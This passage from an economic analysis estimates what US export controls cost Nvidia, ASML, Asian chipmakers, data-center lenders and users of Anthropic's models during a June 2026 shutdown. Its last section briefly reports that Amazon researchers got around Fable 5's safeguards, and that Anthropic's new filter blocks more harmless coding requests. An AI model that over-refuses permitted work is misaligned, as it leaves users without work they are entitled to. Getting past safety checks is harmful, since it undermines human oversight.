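Adding the write-down to the lost sales would count the cost of making the chips twice. Suppose Nvidia had already spent $4.5 billion making chips that would have sold for $10 billion. The ban deprives it of that $10 billion, which consists of $5.5 billion in lost profit and $4.5 billion in wasted costs. A total of $14.5 billion would overstate the loss by $4.5 billion.

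Nvidia recovered few of its lost H20 sales after the US government let it sell the chip to China again in return for 15% of the proceeds. BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, a summary of what managers told investors, reports H20 sales of about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October 2025. The government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

Sales recovered somewhat in 2026, then stopped again. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H20 and H200, in the quarter that ended in October 2026. In November, the company announced that it had stopped shipping them, and it left Chinese data-center sales out of its next forecast.

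| Quarter ending | Total revenue | H20 or other licensed Hopper sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | $4.6 billion | 10.4% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | About $0.05 billion | 0.1% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $2.4 billion | 2.1% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | About $130 billion | None | 0% |

If the $2.4 billion consisted entirely of H200s that passed through the United States, the 25% import tariff would have been at most about $600 million. Nvidia could afford that, because at its usual gross margin of about 75%, a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. Even if Nvidia paid the whole $25 tariff, it would keep about $50. A charge on licensed sales costs the seller much less than a ban, as long as customers are still willing to buy.

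The halt came while Nvidia still had American approval, so the revenue lost after it can't be blamed only on the American license rules. Earlier bans may, however, have encouraged Chinese buyers to look elsewhere.

Meanwhile, the rest of Nvidia's business grew so fast that investors could hardly notice the lost Chinese sales. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives a revenue forecast of about $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, up 12% from the previous quarter, even without sales to data centers in China.

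Nvidia's H20 sales in the April 2025 quarter, plus the H20s it could not ship, came to $7.1 billion, or 15% of what its revenue would have been had it shipped them all. If China had kept that share, Nvidia would have sold about $20 billion of AI chips there in the October 2026 quarter, $18 billion more than it did. This is a rough upper estimate of the lost sales, because Chinese customers were probably stockpiling in early 2025, which would make 15% too high for a normal quarter.

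The estimate also assumes that Nvidia could have made an extra $18 billion worth of chips. Memory and foundry capacity were scarce, so Nvidia would have had to divert most of the chips for China from other customers and would have gained little revenue overall. Its loss in that quarter was therefore probably far below $18 billion. Later losses would be larger if supply caught up with demand elsewhere, because Nvidia would then have spare chips that it could not sell in China, formerly one of its largest markets.

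### Waiting for a license

Exporters that may still sell to China, or anywhere else that requires a license, often wait months for a decision. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports a survey of technology exporters from January to March 2026. By law, BIS has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. Of the exporters that answered, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days, a third reported more than 300, and only 22% reported waits within that limit. In 2023, BIS's own average was 38 days.

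More than half of the exporters had lost business because of delays, and 62% said delays had damaged relationships with customers. Of those that disclosed the value of their delayed exports, 76% reported more than $10 million. The median wait was 210 days for exporters with China as a main market and 135 days for the others. Some had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out the status of an application.

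A delay costs money even if BIS eventually approves the sale. If a company has $10 million tied up in finished goods and pays 8% a year for its capital, waiting 180 days costs about $400,000, or 4% of the shipment. AI chips also go out of date during the wait. At the rate of progress Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the chip cost of a given amount of computing falls by about 16% in six months, so a customer has reason to demand a discount or buy a newer chip from another company.

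The survey probably exaggerates how common these problems are. Only 31 exporters gave substantive answers, trade associations distributed the questions, and companies with bad experiences had more reason to reply. The 38-day average covers all license applications, while two thirds of the respondents were in the chip industry, where many cases are harder. CSIS acknowledges these limits and adds that it could not separate licenses for China from those for allied countries.

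Companies also spend money on compliance. About 40% of respondents to the CSIS survey had hired consultants or lawyers to help them get licenses, 42% had paid to store goods while they waited, and 20% were reorganizing their business to avoid certain controlled products. CSIS gives no total for these costs. Nearly all the respondents had more than 500 employees and full-time compliance staff, so the survey largely misses smaller exporters, which spread the same legal fees over fewer sales.

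## Costs to allied firms and Chinese retaliation

American export controls also cost foreign companies sales in China, especially the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms that make chip equipment and memory. Some of these firms gained at first by taking business that American competitors had to give up. China's retaliation then hurt companies that had never sold chips there, such as carmakers.

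### How US rules bind foreign companies

BIS can restrict exports of foreign-made machines through the foreign direct product rule. The October 2022 rules also bar Americans, including those who work for foreign companies, from helping advanced Chinese chip plants without a license. Within days, ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print circuit patterns on silicon, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

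Washington also persuades allied governments to adopt their own export controls. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of chip-making equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands followed that September. Many observers see the Dutch restrictions as part of American policy, according to The Independent's *ASML made record $11.5 billion profit in 2025 thanks to AI-driven demand*. If the Dutch government would have restricted some of these machines without American pressure, ASML's losses on those machines are not a cost of the American controls.

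### ASML's sales to China

ASML has never had permission to sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese customers buy its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) models, but their share of its machine sales still rose after the controls began. The figures below come from Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog-Fueled Surge* (2026), ICT Business' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026*, The Edge Singapore and yam News' *ASML對陸設備銷售暴增109％ 美國加碼出口管制難阻中國半導體擴產* (2026).

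| Period | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 8% |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% |
| Full year 2024 | 41% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 27% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 42% |
| Full year 2025 | 33% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 23% |

In 2023 many customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, so ASML could fill its backlog of Chinese orders. Chinese chipmakers also had reason to import machines before the Dutch license requirement began. Some of the decline since then would therefore have happened even if the rules had not tightened again.

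The fall in China's share also exaggerates the decline in ASML's sales to China, because its sales elsewhere have grown rapidly. ASML's *Financial performance* puts its machine sales at €24.5 billion in 2025, and China's 33% share of that is about €8.1 billion. For 2026, yam News reports that ASML expects total sales to grow 36%, to about €44 billion, with China accounting for about 20%, or €8.9 billion. The 2026 figure includes servicing and the 2025 figure does not, so sales to China may have fallen somewhat, but by far less than the drop from 33% to 20% suggests.

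ASML has repeatedly underestimated Chinese demand. In July 2025 it forecast that China would provide about 25% of that year's sales, according to Caixin Global. It expected Chinese sales to "decline significantly" in 2026, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch tech giant ASML posts bumper profits, eyes bright AI future* (2026). In January 2026 its forecasts implied Chinese sales of €6.8 billion to €7.8 billion for the year. By July ASML (2026) had raised its forecast for total sales and still expected about 20% to come from China, because demand there had grown along with demand elsewhere. The extra Chinese demand came mainly from makers of logic chips, which process data, for the domestic market.

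None of this shows what ASML would have sold without controls. Chinese chipmakers would presumably have bought some of its extreme ultraviolet machines, but ASML could not have made many more of them. According to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can't keep up* (2026), the company had record sales of €11.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still could not keep up with AI demand. As with Nvidia, losing a customer costs ASML less when it cannot meet demand. The 1,700 job cuts that ASML announced in January 2026 were aimed mainly at managers and IT staff and came in a year of record profit, so they are not evidence of harm from the controls either.

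### Tokyo Electron and backfilling

Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest maker of chip equipment, competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research in machines that deposit and etch layers of material. It therefore stood to gain when the United States restricted its own companies nine months before Japan restricted its own.

China provided about a quarter of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2023 and about 44% in the following year. Part of the increase reflects a fall in the company's total sales, from about ¥2.2 trillion to ¥1.8 trillion, as memory makers elsewhere cut spending. In yen, sales to China rose by roughly half, less than the change in share suggests. China's share peaked at just under 50% in the quarter to June 2024.

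Backfilling probably explains only part of that rise. ASML's Chinese sales surged at the same time, even though it has no American competitor to replace in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns. Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment from suppliers of all nationalities, including the American firm Applied Materials. The New York Fed study provides better evidence of backfilling, because it found that suppliers in allied countries gained revenue.

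Backfilling leads Washington to press its allies to adopt the same export controls. Suppose a Chinese plant plans to buy $60 million of etching machines from an American company and $40 million from a Japanese one. The United States bans the American sale, and the Japanese company replaces $45 million of it. The American company loses $60 million of sales, but the plant still gets 85% of the equipment it wanted. If Japan then adopts the same ban, the plant gets none of the equipment.

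Under a joint ban, the Japanese company's sales are $85 million lower than under a purely American ban, but only $40 million lower than with no controls. When an ally joins late, its companies lose both their original sales and the gain from backfilling, so they will resist more strongly the longer they have had that gain.

China's restrictions on American companies create the same opportunity. In May 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from Micron, an American company whose main rivals are Samsung and SK Hynix. American officials had reportedly already asked South Korea to discourage the two companies from making up the lost supply.

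### Samsung and SK Hynix in China

Samsung and SK Hynix face a different risk because they own large memory plants in China that need American equipment. By common industry estimates, Samsung's plant in Xi'an makes 30% to 40% of its flash memory, which stores data, and SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi makes about 40% of its DRAM, the working memory in computers.

The October 2022 rules would have required licenses for the equipment that Samsung and SK Hynix buy for their plants in China, but BIS gave both companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it made them "validated end-users", a status that lets a plant receive approved goods without a separate license for each shipment. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw that status at the end of the year. It expected about 1,000 more license applications a year as a result. On the next trading day, SK Hynix's shares fell by about 5%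 and Samsung's by about 3%, not adjusted for the wider market.

At the end of December the United States approved the two companies' equipment shipments for 2026. The plants avoided a stoppage, but an annual approval is a poor basis for an investment that takes years to pay off. BIS had also said it intended to let foreign-owned plants keep operating but not expand or upgrade.

A plant that cannot upgrade becomes uncompetitive over time. Suppose processing a silicon wafer costs $2,000. The old plant gets 100 units of memory from it, at $20 each, while an upgraded rival gets 150, at about $13 each. If the price is $18, the old plant loses $2 on every unit. But at the very high memory prices of 2026, even an old plant makes money, so the cost to Samsung and SK Hynix may appear only when prices fall.

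### The MATCH Act

A bill in Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would set a deadline for allies rather than rely on persuading them. It would give the US government 150 days to assess whether they had adopted comparable restrictions on selling and servicing chip-making equipment. If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their companies' equipment, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

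The bill would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML expects to sell China about $10 billion of equipment and services in 2026, so losing that much would mean losing nearly all its Chinese business. At ASML's forecast gross margin of about 56%, it would lose roughly €4.5 billion of gross profit a year if it found no other buyers.

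ASML would probably find some buyers to replace its Chinese customers. It plans to increase its capacity for immersion machines, the more advanced DUV models, by 30% in both 2027 and 2028 to meet demand. Replacing Chinese buyers of its simpler machines would be harder, because demand outside China for equipment to make ordinary chips was weak in 2025. A ban on servicing could also idle machines that Chinese customers had already paid for. That would give other customers who fear American sanctions a reason to prefer a supplier that the United States cannot restrict.

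*ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that Chinese customers have little motivation to develop alternatives while they can buy from ASML, and that China has a "very, very long" way to go to catch up. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) also quotes him as saying he sees no competitive threat from Chinese lithography makers.

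ASML has an obvious interest in making this argument, but the argument fits what happened to American steel users after 2002. Customers would probably return to ASML after a short ban because of its technical lead, but a long ban would give Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers and time to improve.

The Dutch government objects on grounds of sovereignty as well as cost. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it." The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has said that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

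Supporters in Congress have attached the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, which lawmakers aim to pass before the end of 2026. In early December Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said that the act was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support to keep restricting China's access to advanced chip technology. The act could affect Tokyo Electron, Canon and Nikon as well as ASML, according to IO+.

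### Data centers and lenders in Southeast Asia

The rule of November 19, 2026 moved the cost to companies that own, finance and build data centers in Southeast Asia. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. It also restricts remote access by Chinese companies anywhere.

Malaysia has the most to lose. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35% of all investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit.

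No public data show how much of the region's capacity serves Chinese firms. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 32% of working capacity in the four countries has Chinese owners or tenants. In Malaysia and Thailand, the share is above 45%. The four-country share could be as high as 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese.

Lenders reacted within weeks. AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a loan to Zankore, an Indonesian company that rents out computing power. The loan, signed in September, provides up to $3.1 billion to buy Nvidia chips and build data-center infrastructure. Zankore's banks, which include Citigroup and ING, now want to know whether the chips can legally go to Indonesia and whether the United States might delay, deny or withdraw a license. The banks'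 effort to spread the loan among more lenders has stalled, and Zankore has not drawn any of the money.

The rule also affects projects outside the region. Lenders are asking whether PaleBlueDot, a California company seeking about $600 million, needs a license for a site in South Korea that would serve the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu.

Waiting for a chip license is expensive because an operator owes many of its costs whether or not it has the chips. Suppose a company has borrowed $400 million at 8% for land, a building and power connections, and then waits six months for a license. It pays $16 million in interest while collecting no rent, and may also owe money for electricity it has reserved. If the license never comes, it must find a tenant who can legally use the building. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may require borrowers to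 show a license before drawing money for chips.

The total damage is still unclear. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen", but added that operators had reserved large amounts of power in anticipation of demand, so they might never have built some of it anyway. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centers between January and December 2, 2026, up 45% from 2025. Nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the growth does not show that lending has held up since.

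Garcia Herrero expects owners to lose more than banks. Chinese-linked operators are the most exposed because they need licenses both to buy chips and to serve their main tenants. Bridge and DayOne, which depend heavily on TikTok's owner ByteDance, hold 35% of the ten largest operators' capacity. American private equity firms own four of the ten and are considering selling them, but may now get lower prices. Of the $48 billion in syndicated loans to Southeast Asian data centers since 2023, Garcia Herrero traces only $3.6 billion to the projects most dependent on Chinese owners and tenants. That figure is a minimum because the data are incomplete.

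American cloud companies may gain, since they don't need licenses for their own chips in these countries and could rent the space that Chinese tenants leave. That would also reduce the building owners' losses.

Lawmakers want to include several other export control measures in the defense bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026).

### China's controls on minerals

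China answered the 2018 tariffs mainly with tariffs of its own. Since 2023 it has increasingly used export controls on minerals, which do more harm because China dominates production of those minerals. It makes about 98% of the world's newly produced gallium, a metal used in radar and power chips, and much of its germanium, which is used in fiber-optic cable and infrared lenses. It also refines most rare earths, metals needed for strong magnets.

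The Chinese government often gives national security as its reason, so the timing of each measure is the best guide to what provoked it.

| Announced | What came shortly before | Chinese measure | Most likely a response to |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Dutch and Japanese controls on chip equipment | Licenses for gallium and germanium | Chip controls |
| October 2023 | Tighter US limits on AI chips | Licenses for more types of graphite | Chip controls |
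| December 2024 | US controls on memory and chip equipment | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Chip controls |
| February 2025 | A 10% US tariff on Chinese goods | Licenses for tungsten, indium and three other metals | Tariffs |
| April 2025 | Much higher US tariffs | Licenses for seven rare earths and their magnets | Tariffs |
| October 2025 | Extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries | Licenses for five more rare earths and for foreign goods containing Chinese ones | Export controls |

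The measures China took after chip controls raised prices but caused few reported stoppages. Chinese exports of gallium and germanium fell almost to zero in August 2023, then partly recovered as the government issued licenses. Germanium's price in Europe more than doubled between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, though strong demand may also have contributed.

In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American GDP by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. Using a model of how a shortage spreads from one industry to the next, it expected gallium's price to rise by more than 150% and germanium's by 26%. Germanium's price rose by far more than that, so the model may understate how hard the metal is to replace. Even a loss several times larger than the estimate would be small for the country, although much of it would fall on chipmakers.

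China's licensing requirement for rare earth exports, which followed tariffs in April 2025, did more visible damage. The price agency Argus reported that the European price of dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, rose from $230 to $850 a kilogram in about a month. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May because it lacked magnets, and Suzuki stopped making its Swift car in Japan. European parts suppliers reported that several production lines had shut down and that China had approved only about a quarter of their license applications.

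These stoppages show how a shortage differs from a tariff. If the magnets in a $40,000 car cost $50, a 25% tariff on them would add $12.50 to the cost of the car, but without the magnets the factory cannot finish the car. The cost of a shortage therefore depends on how long stocks last and how quickly buyers find a substitute, and has little to do with the price of the mineral.

China and the United States agreed to a truce at the end of October 2025. China suspended its October rare earth controls and later its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but it kept the licensing requirements it had introduced in April. Garcia Herrero says the truce now ends on January 10 and argues that rare earths still give China great leverage. The November 2026 rule and the MATCH Act both raise the risk that China will use that leverage.

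### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that cost a few cents each and go into almost every car. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. On September 29, 2025, BIS extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, which would have included Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch government used an emergency law from 1952 to take power over Nexperia's major decisions, and a Dutch court soon suspended its Chinese chief executive. On October 4 China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. The company had been sending about 70% of its European-made chips to China for packaging, so carmakers quickly ran short of chips.

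Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada. It forecast that it would lose about 110,000 vehicles and ¥150 billion (around $1 billion) of operating profit because of the shortage. China agreed to let exports resume after President Trump met President Xi at the end of October, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. Supplies remained uncertain because Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese operations were still in dispute.

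American rules were partly responsible for the dispute. Court documents show that American officials told the Dutch government in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its chief executive to win an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and said it feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. China imposed its export ban in response to the Dutch order. Honda's loss is therefore partly a cost of American export controls, specifically the restrictions on a particular owner rather than the limits on AI chips. Those restrictions extended to Nexperia, whose customers had no quick substitute for its products.

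## What the June 2026 export controls on AI models cost users

In June 2026, an American export control cut off almost all users, American and foreign, from Anthropic's two most advanced AI models for about 18 days. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products, so most probably lost little, but no public data measure the loss.

### From model weights to access

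Model weights fit into export law fairly easily, because sending them abroad resembles sending blueprints. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first export category for them. It covered models whose developers keep the weights private and that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train:

training operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

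Running together, 25,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would perform 10^19 operations a second and reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 116 days. The rule exempted models whose weights anyone can download.

The rule's three country tiers mainly concerned chips. The 18 partner countries included Britain, Japan and South Korea. Countries in the middle tier, such as India and Poland, faced a default cap of 790 million in total processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could qualify for an exception to the controls on model weights, while others needed a license.

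On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, most of which was due to take effect two days later. The rule's control on model weights would have affected ordinary users little anyway. A company such as Anthropic keeps its weights on servers it controls, and its customers send in text and get text back, which the rule did not restrict.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce treated access through an API, the connection that lets a customer's software use a model, as a release of controlled technology. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said that using software remotely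 is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code.

Commerce relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and on its power to require a license when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about those services, but says it is unprecedented to require a license for every foreign person in the world. The law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item, but Commerce did not identify that item.

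A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS explicit authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that BIS lacked that authority, although lawmakers also write bills to remove doubt about powers an agency already has. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew it before any court had decided whether BIS had that authority.

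### The order and its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to some members of Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. It required a license before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, the company shut off both models for everyone.

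Commerce acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk-intelligence firm, says the researchers' report made the White House worry about China's access to Mythos 5. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of having "refused to fix" the problem.

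Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that the weakness was narrow, that other public models could do the same things, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested several weaker models, including some from other companies, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that they could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had an interest in the results of its own tests, but the government published no evidence contradicting them.

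On June 26 Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain "trusted partners", and those partners' foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 for a group of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, but Fable 5 remained unavailable.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the whole order on June 30, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic had promised to report security risks and malicious use, and to work with the government on how it releases future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement (Cyber Security News, 2026). Fable 5 returned on July 1, but customers using it through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds had to wait longer.

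### What users lost

A user who loses a model usually switches to the next-best one, so the cost is the difference between the two:

loss = (value of the work with Fable 5 − its price) − (value with the next-best model − its price)

Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 and $25 for its older Opus models, according to FutureSearch. Suppose a software firm's debugging is worth $100 per million tokens with Fable 5 and $60 with Opus 4.8. Switching to Opus 4.8 after the shutdown would reduce the firm's gain, net of the token price, from $50 to $35, a loss of $15 per million tokens. If only Fable 5 could do the task, the firm would lose the full $50.

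Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. Shutting off a model that customers had used for a year would cost them far more. But some companies' software switches to the newest model automatically, so they might not have known which of their systems used Fable 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to business customers, recommended tracing every tool that could reach either model, checking which foreign employees had access, and keeping records of the change. Before moving work to another model, companies also had to consider promises to customers, rules on handling data, and any testing their industry requires. Much of this work is the same whether the model is off for a day or a month.

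The order would still have restricted foreign employees if Anthropic had been able to verify nationality. Up to 70% of technical staff at leading AI labs are foreign-born, according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026), but many of them are citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not count as foreign persons. The order also applied only to Anthropic's models, so the paper overstates its reach in concluding that it locked most of the labs' own engineers out of their best models. Still, a company that cannot let some of its engineers use the product they are building has to reorganize their work or apply for licenses. The critic Gary Marcus predicted that the order would drive Chinese-born researchers back to China, but no figures show that it did.

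Security teams lost a tool for defending software. If a team fixed 50 flaws a week with Mythos 5 and 20 without it, two weeks without the model would leave 60 more flaws open to attackers. The first American organizations got Mythos 5 back after 14 days, but on June 30 Anthropic was still negotiating access for other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to such models is becoming part of national cyber defense. They also point out that most successful attacks still exploit basic failings, such as outdated systems, many of which an organization can fix without Mythos 5.

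Users also got back a slightly different product. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new filter that, in over 99% of cases, blocks the technique Amazon reported. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging and sends them to Opus 4.8 instead. It did not say how many requests are affected, so the size of this continuing burden on users is unknown.

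### What Anthropic lost

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the order arrived. On October 26 it published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies must file before a first public sale of stock. Reuters had already seen a copy, and Business Standard carried the Reuters report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic tells investors that the government could take similar action again and that this could cause "significant reputational harm" among customers, partners and employees.

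The warning does not put a dollar figure on the shutdown. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they list what might happen and rarely say how likely it is. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its dispute with the Pentagon, which began in February after the company sought limits on military use of its models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Any customers who left over the summer may therefore have been reacting to the shutdown, the dispute, or both. Commercial customers matter far more to Anthropic's revenue than government agencies, whose contracts bring in less than 1% of it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026).

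The lost sales were probably small next to Anthropic's annual revenue. In July, that revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. At that rate, the company takes in about $3.2 billion in 18 days. If a tenth of that would have come from the two models, the lost sales were at most $320 million. If every customer had moved the same amount of work to Opus at half the price, Anthropic would have lost $160 million. The tenth is an assumption, but the loss would still be small if the share were much larger.

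FutureSearch, a company that makes forecasts with AI, tried to estimate the longer-term damage. It updated its financial forecasts for Anthropic on June 18, while the models were off, and compared them with its forecasts from before the order. It gave each range in brackets an 80% chance of containing the result.

| Forecast | Before the order | During the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Annualized revenue, May 2027 | $93 billion ($58–145 billion) | $93 billion ($58–149 billion) |
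| Annualized revenue from the coding tool Claude Code, May 2027 | $20 billion ($7.5–45 billion) | $21 billion ($11.5–42 billion) |
| Market value 90 days after the share sale | $1.05 trillion ($0.75–1.60 trillion) | $1.09 trillion ($0.63–1.84 trillion) |
| Date of the share sale | December 20, 2026 (September 2026 to May 2027) | December 15, 2026 (September 2026 to April 2028) |
| Chance of a share sale before May 21, 2027 | 88% | 78% |
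| Price of the best public model, per million output tokens, May 2027 | $25 ($15–40) | $50 ($25–65) |

The central forecasts for revenue barely changed, because Claude Code and most of Anthropic's other business ran on models that the order did not cover. Two of the increases had causes other than the order. FutureSearch attributes the higher market value to SpaceX's successful share sale, and the higher price reflects the launch of Fable 5. FutureSearch blames the order for making its pessimistic scenarios worse. In those scenarios, regulators or Anthropic delay Anthropic's share sale, and investors pay less because the government might switch off the company's best product again.

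After Commerce withdrew the order, FutureSearch raised the low end of its range for Anthropic's market value from $627 billion to about $720 billion, recovering about three quarters of the drop from $750 billion. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks earlier than the central forecast from the shutdown. The long delay did not happen, but one outcome cannot show whether 22% was a good estimate of the chance of missing the May deadline. The forecasts also concern Anthropic and its investors, so they provide almost no evidence of what users lost.

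### Whether foreign customers left

Businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning and had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Asianet Newsable reported that the shutdown renewed calls for "sovereign" AI, systems that a country controls itself. But the clearest action by an allied government during those weeks was to work more closely with Anthropic. On June 18 South Korea's science ministry signed an agreement with the company on AI safety and cybersecurity, according to Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*. Anthropic opened an office in Seoul the same day and announced deals with NAVER, Samsung SDS, LG CNS and Nexon. The parties had presumably negotiated these agreements before the order, so the signings show only that the shutdown didn't make them withdraw.

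Other suppliers quickly took advantage of the shutdown. The Chinese company Z.ai released a model the next day and advertised that no border could cut off access to it. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on one from China's Alibaba, and Japan's Sakana AI promoted a new model as free of export control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three launches as responses to the order, and the marketing may have been. But at least Z.ai's model must already have been nearly ready, because training and testing an advanced model takes more than a day.

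Graylin and Rosenwasser cite OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many companies' models, as evidence that customers have moved. Chinese models whose weights anyone can download rose from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, so the order cannot explain the trend. OpenRouter also measures usage in tokens, which favors cheap models. Its users are developers who can switch easily, while a bank with a long contract may not be able to.

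James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, says European and Asian customers are now looking for "less erratic" suppliers, but he gives no figures. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, predicts that foreign users will choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker ones they control. He thinks many countries may accept the weaker ones.

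A difference-in-differences comparison of spending by Anthropic's American and foreign customers could test these predictions. Both groups lost the models in June, so if foreign customers' spending then grew more slowly, the gap would suggest additional distrust among the customers a future order would target. No one has published such a comparison, and Anthropic's total revenue growth can't show the gap because it combines both groups.

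Research on steel users after 2002 gives some reason to doubt that a short shutdown would drive many customers away for good. In Cox's model, customers stayed away because returning to an American supplier was expensive. Switching AI models is usually cheaper than approving a new supplier of car parts, so a customer who left in June could easily have returned in July. Governments and companies that respond by building their own data centers to run downloadable models have less reason to return once they have paid for the chips and hired the staff.

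Even customers who stay may pay for a backup. Suppose a company estimates a 5% chance each year of a shutdown that would cost it $2 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so it is worth spending $50,000 a year to keep a second model tested and ready. The company pays this whether or not another order comes.

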